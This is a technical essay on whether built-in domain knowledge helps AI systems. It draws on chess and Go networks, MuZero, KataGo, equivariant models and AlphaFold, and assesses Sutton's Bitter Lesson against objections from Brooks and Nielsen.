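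But the transformers replaced convolution with structure that suits chess better. Monroe and Chalmers compared three ways of telling a small network where the squares are. The network predicted 57.4% of the target moves when it learned a separate signal for each square. It predicted 58.2% when it learned one value of b_ij for each distance and direction between squares, which is close to convolution's assumption that location doesn't matter. A richer scheme reached 59.3%. That is 1.9 percentage points better than the simplest scheme, while doubling the size of the network added only about 1.5.

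The 2026 design calculates new values of b_ij for all 64 × 64 pairs of squares from the current position. It also represents a move by the squares where the piece starts and lands. The network learns to connect squares that are a rook's move apart without being given the rule for how a rook moves. Monroe and colleagues conclude that fitting a network to the structure of its domain is worthwhile, which is closer to Marcus's general view than to DeepMind's programme of removing built-in knowledge.

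DeepMind's search-free network had less built-in chess structure. It received the position as a string of 77 characters and had to learn which characters stood for neighbouring squares. It still played strongly, so even a built-in grid is unnecessary for strong play when a network has 15 billion evaluations to learn from.

Monroe and Chalmers report matching this network with 30 times less computation, but most of that saving comes from how often the networks run, not from anything to do with the board. Their program runs its network once per move, while DeepMind's runs once for every legal move, which they count as 20 runs. When their network also evaluated every legal move, it used only about 40% less computation than DeepMind's and was 86 points stronger. The two networks also learned from different data, so the remaining advantage may not come from the design alone.

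Two other comparisons in chess are weaker evidence than they look. Ruoss and colleagues trained a convolutional network on their data, and it solved 17.3% of a set of puzzles, while a transformer solved 83.3%. They had not tuned the convolutional network and expected a better design to score much higher. AlphaZero's convolutional network solved 82.0% of a larger set of puzzles without search, so the low score almost certainly reflects the set-up. By contrast, *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess* (2023) found that better input features improved an AlphaZero-style program more than switching to transformers did. But the paper's transformer design also included convolutional blocks, so it did not test a pure transformer like Leela's.

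The evidence from Go is thinner:

- *Vision Transformers for Computer Go* (2023) found that a transformer-based network beat residual networks on ordinary processors but was only equal to them on graphics chips.
- *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested networks that mixed both kinds of block on a 9 × 9 board. Among those that alternated between them, the one that began with a transformer block did worst, which suggests that convolution is useful for the first look at local patterns.
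- KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program when researchers studied it for *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), still used a convolutional network.

Convolution has a drawback in Go too. Tian and colleagues tested their program on 100 ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board. The program still made mistakes late in training, even with four times as many simulations. They suspect a convolutional network memorises particular ladders because it lacks the right bias to learn the general idea.

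Marcus's prediction therefore fails for chess if it is about convolution itself. If "something doing similar work" includes transformers, the prediction is harder to judge, because a transformer also applies the same parameters to every square. The prediction was also about comparable training time, and the 2024 transformer learned from games that an earlier transformer had played well. A fair test would train a transformer and a convolutional network to play Go, both from random parameters and using the same amount of computation.

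### What MuZero's hidden states represent

MuZero learns its own model of the game, but people decided that it should have a model and what that model should predict. Its training does not require the model's hidden states to match the real board.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, investigated what these states contain by adding a decoder, a network trained to redraw the board or screen from the hidden state. They trained small versions of MuZero on 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku (won by getting five stones in a row) and three Atari games. The redrawn boards were clear for the first few predicted moves and blurry after 20. The Atari pictures were worse, and small moving objects, such as the ball in Breakout, often disappeared.

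The training objective included the decoder's errors, so these hidden states were trained partly to store the picture. An ordinary MuZero's hidden states may contain less of it. Adding the decoder's errors did not consistently help or harm play, which suggests that MuZero doesn't need an accurate picture.

The states also differed from real positions in ways that did little harm. One Gomoku search included a move onto an occupied point, and the decoded board became blurry. In another branch, the search continued after Black had won until White also had five in a row, but the predicted value still favoured Black. On average, values stayed accurate for about ten moves after the end of a game, so the model had learned that later moves don't change the result.

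MuZero can plan with an inaccurate model partly because its search averages many values. If one value is 0.3 too high and the next is 0.2 too low, their average is only 0.05 too high. Guei and colleagues found that averaging reduced the errors in Go and Gomoku. In Pong, most errors were in the same direction, so averaging did not help, but the errors stayed within limits. Larger searches improved play in both board games and made no difference in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, scores fell once searches reached thousands of simulations.

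A perfect model would not have helped much in most of Hamrick and colleagues' tasks. When they gave trained agents the real simulator for the final test, the median score rose by only about 2 percentage points. The Ms. Pac-Man score more than doubled with 625 simulations, but the simulator also gave the agent information that the screen does not show, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

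A program that searches needs a learned or supplied model. Atari agents such as R2D2 and MR.Q do well without searching, so the learned model is necessary only for tasks that require search.

### Self-play and a clear result

In board games, every program from AlphaGo Zero to MuZero learned by playing against itself, with the winner determined by the game's rules. Both features assume a lot about the task.

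Self-play requires a fast, exact simulator of the environment. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games in its 40-day run, and most physical tasks can't be repeated that often outside a simulator. Self-play also works best when one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games, the program always has an opponent of its own strength, and a move that beats a strong copy of itself will usually trouble other opponents too. Self-play is less reliable for cooperation. In Luo and Li's kitchen experiment, agents that had practised together collided with unfamiliar partners.

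Self-play can go wrong even in Go. Early in training, Tian and colleagues' network overestimated White's chances, so it resigned too soon as Black and the training games became less varied. Their software corrected for this by sampling equally from games that Black had won and games that White had won.

The result of the game is the only outside information about good play that these programs receive. With an untrained network, the search behaves almost randomly until the last few moves, where it can reach finished games and use their results. The network learns from those moves, which makes its values more reliable slightly earlier in the game, and this process repeats back towards the opening. Tian and colleagues expected their program to learn in this order. The opening moves did lag behind, but the program learned moves 61–120 almost as quickly as moves 121–180. They suspect that the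 network's bias lets it learn easy situations early, wherever they occur in the game.

This process depends on a result that is final and beyond dispute. Before a program could learn to write essays or run a company, someone would have to define success, and an error in that definition would affect everything the program learned.

The search also assumes that both players can see the whole position. In poker, a player doesn't know the opponent's cards, so the search tree has no single known starting position. Schrittwieser and colleagues state that MuZero does not directly address such games. They also left it to later work to add chance events to the learned model.

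Marcus argues that if removing parts leaves a minimal set that is sufficient for one kind of task, that set may also be sufficient for similar tasks, but confidence should fall as the tasks become less similar. For AlphaZero, he defines the kind of task as two-player games with full information, no chance, and a winner and a loser. His examples of other kinds of task include Diplomacy, where players must form alliances, and Civilization, where they must make decisions under uncertainty.

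MuZero's Atari results extend this range to games that have no opponent in the AlphaZero sense and give rewards during play. But these games still run in a simulator, and their designers supplied the score.

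## When does built-in knowledge still help?

Built-in knowledge lets a learner reach a given level of performance with less experience. It helps most when experience is scarce or results are slow to check. DeepMind's game programs mostly had neither problem, because a simulator gave them millions of games and an immediate score. The advantage of built-in knowledge lasts longest when the knowledge is exactly true of the task.

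### Where a flexible learner overtakes a biased one

Suppose a learner with strong built-in assumptions has an error of 0.05 + 1/n after n examples, while a flexible learner has an error of 10/n.

| Examples (n) | Biased learner | Flexible learner |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 180 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.010 |

The errors are equal when 0.05 = 9/n, which gives n = 180. The biased learner has the lower error only when n is below 180. Its assumptions save it a lot of early learning, but they are partly wrong, and no amount of data removes the resulting error of 0.05. Sutton's claim about the long run concerns values of n above such a crossover.

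If the assumptions were exactly true, the 0.05 would disappear and the biased learner would have a tenth of the flexible learner's error at every n. The benefit would still shrink in absolute terms, from 0.45 at 20 examples to 0.009 at 1,000. The example also assumes that both learners improve at the same rate and that the flexible one eventually gets everything right. In practice, a flexible learner can stop improving too early, which may be why reward clipping still helped on Atari even though it distorts the goal of many games.

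How soon a project reaches the crossover depends on how long each example takes to produce. A Go program can play 180 games in minutes, but a laboratory that needs a week for each experiment would take almost three and a half years to run 180.

### Go, chess and StarCraft

The Go program KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computation, and it provides the clearest measurement of how much computation domain knowledge saves. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* reports two-day training runs that each left out one of KataGo's improvements.

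| What the run left out | Specific to Go? | Training time needed for the same strength |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point | Yes | 1.65 times |
| Go features in the input and two small rules about passing | Yes | 1.55 times |
| Summaries of the whole board inside the network | No | 1.60 times |
| Mixing large and small searches | No | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | No | 1.30 times |
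| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then dropping the bad ones from the training target | No | 1.25 times |

Multiplying the factors gives a saving of about 2.6 times from the Go-specific parts and 3.6 times from the general ones, or 9.1 times altogether. Go knowledge was useful, then, but accounted for less than half of the measured saving. David Wu, who wrote KataGo, suspects that the true saving is larger because several of the benefits were still growing when the short runs ended. Differences in software probably explain some of the remaining gap to ELF.

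The ownership predictions help because the result of a game carries little information. If the program loses after misjudging one corner, it learns from the result only that it lost, and it needs many games to work out why. The ownership target shows which of the 361 points it misjudged. KataGo doesn't need these predictions to choose its moves, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) says they serve only to speed up training. Wu concludes more generally that when a result is a sum of parts, a program should also learn to predict the parts.

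Wu's input features include ladders, which Tian and colleagues' program still misread late in training. This knowledge is exact because a short calculation settles whether a ladder works. Wu's training runs were too short to show whether a program without the features would eventually become just as strong.

The evidence from chess is less clear. Stockfish has used a small neural network to evaluate positions since 2020, and its developers later removed the hand-written evaluation entirely. They kept the chess-specific rules that its search uses to skip unpromising moves, and they refine these rules by playing very large numbers of test games. Stockfish still competes at the highest level with this search, but Leela Chess Zero has won tournaments against it. The two programs differ in too many ways to tell from their matches what the hand-refined rules contribute.

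Human examples mattered much more in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build an army and command it in real time. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in 2019, began by imitating human games, and a penalty during later training kept it from straying far from human play. In DeepMind's ablations, agents trained without human data ended up far weaker. A StarCraft II player can give an enormous number of commands at any moment, can't see most of the map, and learns the result only after thousands of decisions, so random play almost never produces a working strategy for self-play to build on. In Go, random play always ends with a winner, and AlphaGo Zero could learn from that.

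### What people bring to a new game

People learn most video games far faster than the agents do. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested how much of this speed comes from prior knowledge. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and spikes, fetches a key and opens a door. They then made versions that looked different but had the same layout, rules and shortest solution. A different group of 120 people played each version, without instructions.

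| Version | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Empty space filled with textures resembling ladders and platforms | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| The same, with every ladder and platform looking different | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
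| Plain objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All these cues hidden | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. Hiding which things were objects slowed people down more than hiding what the objects were, so general assumptions mattered more than specific ones. The 20-minute figure probably understates how hard that version was, because many players gave up and nobody could play for more than 30 minutes.

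Dubey and colleagues trained an agent with a bonus for exploring on a smaller game to check whether the altered games were simply harder to see. The agent needed about 4 million actions, compared with about 3,000 for people. Hiding the meaning of objects made no significant difference to it. It slowed to about half its speed only in the version where similar things no longer looked similar. The researchers attribute this to the similarity assumption built into its convolutional network. They averaged only the runs that succeeded, so the comparison is rough.

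Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess and walked straight to her, which ended the game before they found rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

These experiments show that people's speed depends heavily on prior knowledge, but they don't show that designers have to write that knowledge into agents. People acquire much of it in childhood, and Dubey and colleagues suggest that agents could build it up from earlier tasks. Still, the case for starting from scratch looks weaker, because no human player in the study started that way.

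### Does a true assumption stay useful at scale?

Physical symmetries are the best test of whether built-in knowledge helps when it is exactly true. If you rotate a set of colliding blocks, their later positions rotate with them. An equivariant network f has this property built in, so f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every input x and rotation g, while an ordinary network has to learn it from examples.

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared an equivariant transformer with an ordinary one. Each network saw 3 to 10 simulated objects at two moments and predicted where they would be at the next. The researchers varied the training computation C from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations and fitted the lowest achievable error L for each design:

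L(ordinary) = 1.03 / C^0.268  
L(equivariant) = 0.14 / C^0.236

The equivariant network had about half the error of the other network throughout the range. According to the formulas, the other network's error was 2.3 times as high at the smallest compute budget and 1.8 times as high at the largest. If this trend continued, the two error curves would cross at around 10²⁷ operations, a hundred million times more than the largest experiment used. However, the two exponents are uncertain enough that the curves may never cross.

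Brehmer and colleagues also limited the data while keeping the computation fixed. The equivariant network's lead grew much larger, but it disappeared when they trained the ordinary network for thousands of passes on randomly rotated, shifted and reflected copies of the data. This technique, called data augmentation, also relies on a person knowing the symmetry, but the knowledge enters through the training data instead of the architecture.

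The study covered one task, and both networks were given the information that the objects were rigid. Comparing the networks by operation count also favours the equivariant design, because its software used the hardware less efficiently. Two networks with the same operation count could differ almost tenfold in actual training time.

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found that the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with scale. Their networks, trained on up to 34 million examples, predict the energy of a molecule and the force on each atom. The error fell as C^(−γ), where C is training compute and γ differs for each network design.

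| Symmetry built into the network | γ | Error remaining after a tenfold increase in computation |
|---|---|---|
| None for rotations | 0.142 | 72% |
| Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 67% |
| Distances and angles between atoms | 0.255 | 56% |
| Detailed directional features | 0.403 | 40% |

The same ranking held when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time in hours. But the designs differ in more than symmetry. The third, for example, passes messages that depend on four atoms at once. A comparison within the last design gives better evidence, since making its directional features finer also raised γ. Training the unconstrained network with a penalty for breaking the symmetry left γ unchanged and took six times as much compute per example. This counts against the idea that a soft preference can replace a hard constraint, though they tried only one such penalty.

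In *Scaling Laws for Neural Material Models* (2025), an equivariant network also improved faster than transformers as the data grew, with scaling exponents of 0.242 and 0.052 respectively. However, *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Graph Priors* (2025) describes a plain transformer with a billion parameters that predicted energies and forces about as well as eSEN, the network in the last row of the table, after the same amount of training computation. The transformer had learned the rotational symmetry almost perfectly and also ran faster. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh had excluded plain transformers because they were unstable in training, so the unconstrained network in their study may have been a weak example of a flexible design. The two results are compatible, because a match at one budget can't show which design improves faster.

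An exactly true symmetry still helps at every scale in these controlled comparisons, but a team might reasonably do without it. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that equivariant networks are often hard to train at scale and need careful tuning. A true symmetry also covers only part of a problem. Rocha and colleagues argue that each prediction inherits the weaknesses of every data-fitted part that contributes to it. A network can treat all orientations correctly and still be wrong about how a force changes at distances absent from its training data.

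### From AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence and the sequences of related proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* describes a design based on "the evolutionary, physical and geometric constraints of protein structures", including an equivariant form of attention, which builds in a symmetry. DeepMind later dropped this symmetry in its protein work.

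Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) presented AlphaFold 2's successor in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. AlphaFold 3 starts from randomly placed atoms and moves them step by step into a plausible structure. According to *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction*, it works directly on atomic coordinates, without AlphaFold 2's reference frames for amino acids, side-chain angles or penalties for chemically impossible shapes. It also has no built-in rotational symmetry and relies on data augmentation instead.

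This change has influenced other researchers. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) calls AlphaFold 3 the most notable example of a move towards plain transformers for molecules. It attributes the move to augmentation, which gives similar performance with simpler and more efficient software. But *Zatom-1* (2026) challenges the resulting consensus, reporting that an equivariant version of its own transformer for molecules learned faster and scored higher than the original.

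AlphaFold 3 is weak evidence against built-in knowledge in general, because the task changed along with the design. AlphaFold 2 handled proteins, while AlphaFold 3 also handles DNA, RNA, ions and drug-like molecules. Much of the old built-in knowledge, such as a reference frame for amino acids, no longer applied to the whole task. Rotational symmetry does hold for all these molecules, and the motive for removing it was simplicity. AlphaFold 3 also kept some domain knowledge, since it still uses the sequences of related proteins, though *Analysing protein complexes in plant science* notes that the part that processes them is smaller and simpler.

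### Knowledge supplied for part of the training

A designer can also supply knowledge early in training and withdraw it later. In *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026) tried this with small language models learning addition. Earlier research had found that trained language models represent numbers on a kind of helix. Each number x has a position on several circles, given by cos(2πx/T) and sin(2πx/T) for periods T such as 10 and 100, and a coordinate for its size. On the circle with period 10, 47 and 57 share a position because they have the same last digit.

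Hong and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

L = L(task) + λ(1 − similarity)

The similarity measures how closely the arrangement of numbers inside the model matches the helix, and λ sets how strongly the term pulls the arrangement toward that shape. The researchers applied the term only between 5% and 40% of the way through training.

When addition problems made up 2% of the training text, a 53-million-parameter model's accuracy on unseen sums averaged 18% over the course of training. Adding the helix term raised that average to 70%. Each version used its own best learning rate, and the helix version did better in all eight paired runs. When the researchers shuffled the helix, assigning its positions to the wrong numbers, the gain disappeared, and in a setting with more arithmetic the shuffled version lowered accuracy by 24 points. An extra training signal of the same strength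 therefore did not help without the correct structure.

The advantage shrank with more data, as in the crossover example. After four times as much text, the averages were 69% without the helix and 85% with it. When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned larger, partly trained models, the helix became harmful once a model could solve about 80% of the problems without it. A version that switched off when training accuracy reached 50% kept the early gain of 11 points and cut the later harm from 3.9 points to 0.5. Removing an imperfect bias partway through training can therefore keep most of its early benefit and avoid most of the later harm.

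The helix also has to suit the calculation. Adding a given number moves all numbers around the circles by the same angle, but multiplying does not. In models that learned both operations, the helix raised accuracy on addition and lowered it on multiplication by 11 to 12 points. It helped little when the model received numbers digit by digit, because the digits already supplied the same information.

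In another experiment, the researchers supplied six structures at once, for numbers, physical dimensions, cities, countries and two abstract systems. Accuracy rose on all six, and keeping the terms on until the end of training gave the best final results. But five of the structures encoded the answers to the test questions, so the gains mainly show that a model can use information it is given. In fine-tuning tests on 36 kinds of concept, only numbers and months gained reliably from a structure that did not contain the answers. The models trained from scratch had at most 1.07 billion parameters and 1.2 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words), far less than commercial language models. The method may help less where data is plentiful.

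### When feedback is slow

AlphaGo Zero could use the rules of Go to score each finished game immediately. *The FIL Hypothesis* argues that purely data-driven methods will reach a limit on tasks such as chemical synthesis, where checking an answer takes hours or weeks. It calls this checking time the "feedback information loop" (FIL). A million checks take about 12 days at one second each and about 114 years at one hour each.

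If a project has a time B, each check takes τ and k checks can run in parallel, it can make M = kB/τ attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^M

Expert knowledge helps more when a system can make only a few attempts. If each attempt takes an hour to check and checks run one at a time, the system can make 168 attempts in a week. If each attempt has a 0.001 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 15%. Expert knowledge that raised the chance per attempt to 0.01 would increase this to about 82%. If each check took one second, the system could make 604,800 attempts, and success would be almost certain with or without that knowledge. A learned model of the environment, like DreamerV3's, could replace some of the real checks, but it needs real results to learn from first.

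In the paper's experiment, language models had to write 100 programs for graphics chips, where checking a program takes roughly 2 to 30 minutes. In the baseline, the model repeatedly revised its program after feedback. In the other version, people had divided the work into stages (compile, run, give the right answer, run faster), and the prompt specified which stage had failed and what to concentrate on.

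| Model | Correct programs, baseline | Correct programs, staged prompts |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 21% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 9% | 20% |
| Qwen3-30B | 2% | 12% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, with extra training on code | 22% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5% | 2% |

The staged prompts helped most of the larger models write correct programs, but rarely made the programs faster than the standard versions. The prompts also contain very little domain knowledge, since much the same advice would apply to almost any programming task.

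The experiment does not test the hypothesis directly because the researchers never varied the delay. The comparison between the two 30-billion-parameter Qwen models suggests a different condition, that expert knowledge helps when a model lacks relevant data. Extra training on code raised the baseline from 2% to 22%, and the prompts then added almost nothing. A direct test of the hypothesis would keep the task and the model fixed, vary the number of checks allowed in a given time, and measure whether expert knowledge helps more when fewer checks are allowed.

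## Do these results support Sutton's argument for general-purpose methods?

Built-in knowledge helps most when a system can make only a few attempts. Richard Sutton argues that researchers should focus on general methods because computation keeps getting cheaper, which lets systems make many attempts. DeepMind's results support part of this argument by showing that programs can reach top performance with little domain knowledge if they can practise in a fast simulator. The results are much weaker evidence that the knowledge would have held the programs back, because DeepMind usually changed the knowledge, the network and the amount of computation at the same time. The dispute has since moved to language models, which learn from human writing and now make major mathematical discoveries.

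### Sutton's premises and examples

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws on 70 years of AI research. His argument has four premises:

1. The cost of computation falls exponentially, so far more of it becomes available within slightly more time than a typical research project takes.
2. Knowledge that researchers build into their systems always helps in the short term.
3. In the long run, systems that depend on this knowledge stop improving, and the knowledge can even get in the way.
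4. Breakthroughs eventually come from search and learning, which keep improving as computation grows.

Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only methods of discovery and let the system find out for itself about space, objects, symmetries and everything else in the world. He accepts that knowledge and computation could work together in principle, but thinks they compete in practice. His reasons are that time spent on one is lost to the other, researchers become attached to their approach, and added knowledge complicates a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

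Sutton's examples come from four fields. In chess, Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Go programs followed the same pattern 20 years later, using learning from self-play as well as search. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models that did much more computation beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

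The chess example does not clearly support Sutton's argument. Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer, points out in his notes on Sutton's essay that Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second but evaluated them using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge. One feature applied to a rook behind its own pawn. If the pawn could capture an enemy pawn, the rook got about half the credit it would have had on an open file. Deep Blue's designers considered this feature critical in the second game against Kasparov. They had added many others after experts analysed games that earlier versions lost.

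Nielsen therefore calls Deep Blue a hybrid. Deep Blue still fits a weaker version of Sutton's claim, since it relied more on search than its rivals did. AlphaZero is a better example for Sutton because it had no hand-made chess features.

Nielsen also objects to Sutton's choice of fields. Nobody uses deep learning to build an operating system or a pocket calculator, and in factoring large numbers, human understanding of algorithms has brought more progress than faster chips. Sutton could reply that he was writing about AI, but Nielsen thinks this makes the argument too easy, because people tend to call a problem "AI" when methods based on human understanding have trouble with it.

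### Testing the premises

DeepMind's experiments show how far one laboratory could get with an exceptional supply of computation, but they do not test the first premise, which is about the price of computation. AlphaZero needed 5,000 TPUs just to generate its training games, and few other teams at the time could have paid for the hardware needed to drop so much built-in knowledge.

Sutton's second premise, that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, fits most of the results. AlphaGo's hand-made features added about 115 Elo points, and a network trained on human games was stronger than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero for most of the first day of training. But "always" is too strong, because knowledge from one domain can hurt in another. Hessel and colleagues found that the Atari heuristics, taken together, lowered performance on control tasks.

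The third premise has the weakest support. DeepMind showed that its programs could do without human games, Go features and symmetries, but Sutton's argument also requires evidence that programs that kept them would have stopped improving sooner. The best evidence for this is inconclusive. The network trained on human games only imitated people, and AlphaGo Master may have lost to AlphaGo Zero because its network was smaller. Nothing suggests that using Go's symmetries had limited AlphaGo Zero. Hessel and colleagues' Atari agent still did worse overall without reward clipping.

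The fourth premise holds in Go, where Tian and colleagues gained about 200 Elo points each time they doubled the number of simulations per move. On Atari, however, the benefit of search during play levelled off at about 100 simulations. MuZero scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge after 20 billion frames, so a general method can use a great deal of computation without learning anything if it never finds a reward.

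Better design can also improve play as much as a large increase in computation. AlphaGo Zero's residual layers and combined network added about 1,200 Elo points with the same search. If each doubling of search adds 200 points, a program would need six doublings, or 64 times as much search, to gain that much. The conversion is rough because the two figures come from different programs. Residual layers are a general idea and contain no Go knowledge, so Sutton could welcome them, but they came from human insight rather than cheaper chips.

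A proper test would vary knowledge and computation independently. Researchers could train one program with Go knowledge and one without it, each at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of computation. If Sutton's third premise is correct, the program without the knowledge will overtake the other at some level of computation. If it instead always needs the same multiple of the other program's computation to match it, the knowledge provides a permanent advantage.

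The closest published experiments are on physical symmetries, by Brehmer and colleagues and by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh. Networks with built-in symmetry outperformed those without it at every compute budget tested, and in the study of molecules the gap grew with compute. These results count directly against Sutton's advice, since he lists symmetries among the things researchers should leave out. But both studies concern knowledge that is exactly true, unlike most of what people know about Go or Atari.

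### How long is "ultimately"?

Sutton writes that general methods are "ultimately the most effective". Nielsen replies that "ultimately" could mean 5 years or 100, and a research team has to choose a method now. He guesses that on 1997 computers, AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue, though he admits he has no evidence for this.

KataGo's measurements allow a rough estimate of how long a team without Go-specific knowledge would need to wait to catch up. KataGo's Go-specific parts reduced the computation needed for a given strength by a factor of about 2.6, or 1.4 doublings. If the computation that a dollar buys doubles every two years, the team can match today's KataGo on the same budget in less than three years. If it doubles every 20 years, the wait is about 28 years. The strength of Sutton's argument therefore depends heavily on his first premise.

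In *A Better Lesson*, published a week after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that premise. He reports that some computer architects see the doubling time for computation on a single chip moving from one year to twenty. Nielsen also expects a gradual slowdown, but thinks that specialised chips and three-dimensional designs could still make computation a million times cheaper over the next few decades. That would take 20 doublings, or one every year and a half over 30 years. Even if chips don't get cheaper, a company with a larger budget can get more computation for a while by buying more of them.

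Built-in knowledge can still be useful as chips improve, though. If it always saves a factor of 2.6, a team with both the knowledge and the newer chips will still be ahead of a team with only the chips. Sutton's best answer is that someone who spends three years writing Go features could have spent that time on a method that works in many domains. That is a good reason for a laboratory with DeepMind's aims to leave Go features out, but a team that only wants a strong Go program has less reason to do so.

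Danilo Rezende, a DeepMind researcher whom Nielsen quotes, suggests that the lesson applies more where domain knowledge is "weak or hard to express mathematically". This fits the evidence well. Go players' sense of a good position is hard to put into code, and AlphaZero learned to judge positions better than they do. The rotational symmetry of a molecule can be written in one line of mathematics, and building it into a model still improves results in controlled tests.

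### Human ideas inside general methods

Brooks objects that the successes of learning also depend on human design. People designed convolution so that a network can recognise an object anywhere in an image, and he thinks that making the network learn this would increase the computation required by many orders of magnitude. Marcus made a similar point about AlphaZero's tree search. Attention, the operation that lets a transformer relate any part of its input to any other, could be another example.

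Sutton wants researchers to build in methods for discovering things, but not the discoveries themselves. Search and gradient-based learning clearly count as such methods. Convolution is harder to place. Sutton approves of modern vision networks because they use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", yet convolution is itself an assumption about space and symmetry, the kind he tells researchers not to build in.

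Sutton's lesson becomes empty if people call a design "general" whenever it wins. It would be better to ask how much a design assumes about the task and, separately, whether its advantage grows or shrinks with computation. Attention is a good example of what Sutton recommends, since it assumes little and works for text, chess and molecules. Exact symmetries are a counterexample, because they assume a lot and their advantage can still grow with computation.

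Brooks also argues that learning moves human work elsewhere instead of removing it. He describes a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in any light. A designer could build in a correction for the light. He thinks that collecting and labelling enough images for a network to learn this correction would be building in knowledge just as much.

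The DeepMind systems confirm Brooks's point that some of the human design work moves elsewhere. Hessel and colleagues replaced the hand-set discount with a learned one but then had to choose a meta-learning rate, and DiscoRL's designers had to choose its training environments. But the total amount of work can still fall. One meta-learning rate served 57 games and 28 control tasks, whereas the best discount differs from task to task. Brooks's argument is stronger for methods that need a new data set for each task than for designs that serve many tasks.

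Brooks's remaining objections are that only very large companies can afford to train the biggest networks, and that these networks use too much energy to be practical for small robots. He estimates that the computers in a self-driving car use about 2,500 watts and the human brain 20. He wants researchers to compare the total resources each solution uses, including human effort and energy. This is a fair standard for engineering, and AlphaZero does badly by it compared with KataGo. But it doesn't refute Sutton's prediction about eventual performance, because a method that is expensive now could still perform best once its cost has fallen.

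A reader commenting on Brooks's essay proposes a sensible middle position of building in knowledge that excludes wrong solutions without excluding right ones. Exact symmetries are knowledge of this kind, unlike reward clipping.

### Whether algorithmic progress helps Sutton's case

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gives figures that seem to contradict the emphasis on computation. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, most of the Claude language models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan attributes this efficiency to rapid algorithmic progress and argues that training computation is no longer a sufficient guide to what a model can do.

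This counts against the popular summary of the bitter lesson, that researchers only need to add more computation. It would count against Sutton's own argument if most of the algorithmic progress came from expert knowledge about particular subjects, but he would expect progress from better learning methods.

Some of the figures support Sutton's argument. Language models first learn to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and receive rewards. Kaplan explains that the pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, does not depend on the reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that the successive models Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3, which had extensive reinforcement learning, scored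 149, while GPT-4.5 scored 137 despite a better pretraining loss. The models were tested with different settings, so small gaps may mean little.

The timing of recent progress is consistent with this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its own index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. This speedup roughly coincided with the spread of models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, though other things changed in the same period.

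Other parts of "algorithmic progress" fit Sutton's argument less well. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines algorithmic progress as a reduction in the computation needed to reach a given capability, through better algorithms or better data. If a company pays mathematicians to write solutions for its model to learn from, the model needs less computation, so the gain counts as algorithmic. But the gain comes from human knowledge, supplied through the data instead of the program.

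Gains from better algorithms are also hard to separate from gains from more computation. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements help little or not at all in small training runs but a lot in large ones. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the new algorithms seem to be about 3.3 times as efficient. At the old budget of 10²⁵ operations, they are only 2.5 times as efficient. The rest of the gain appeared because the company also used more computation.

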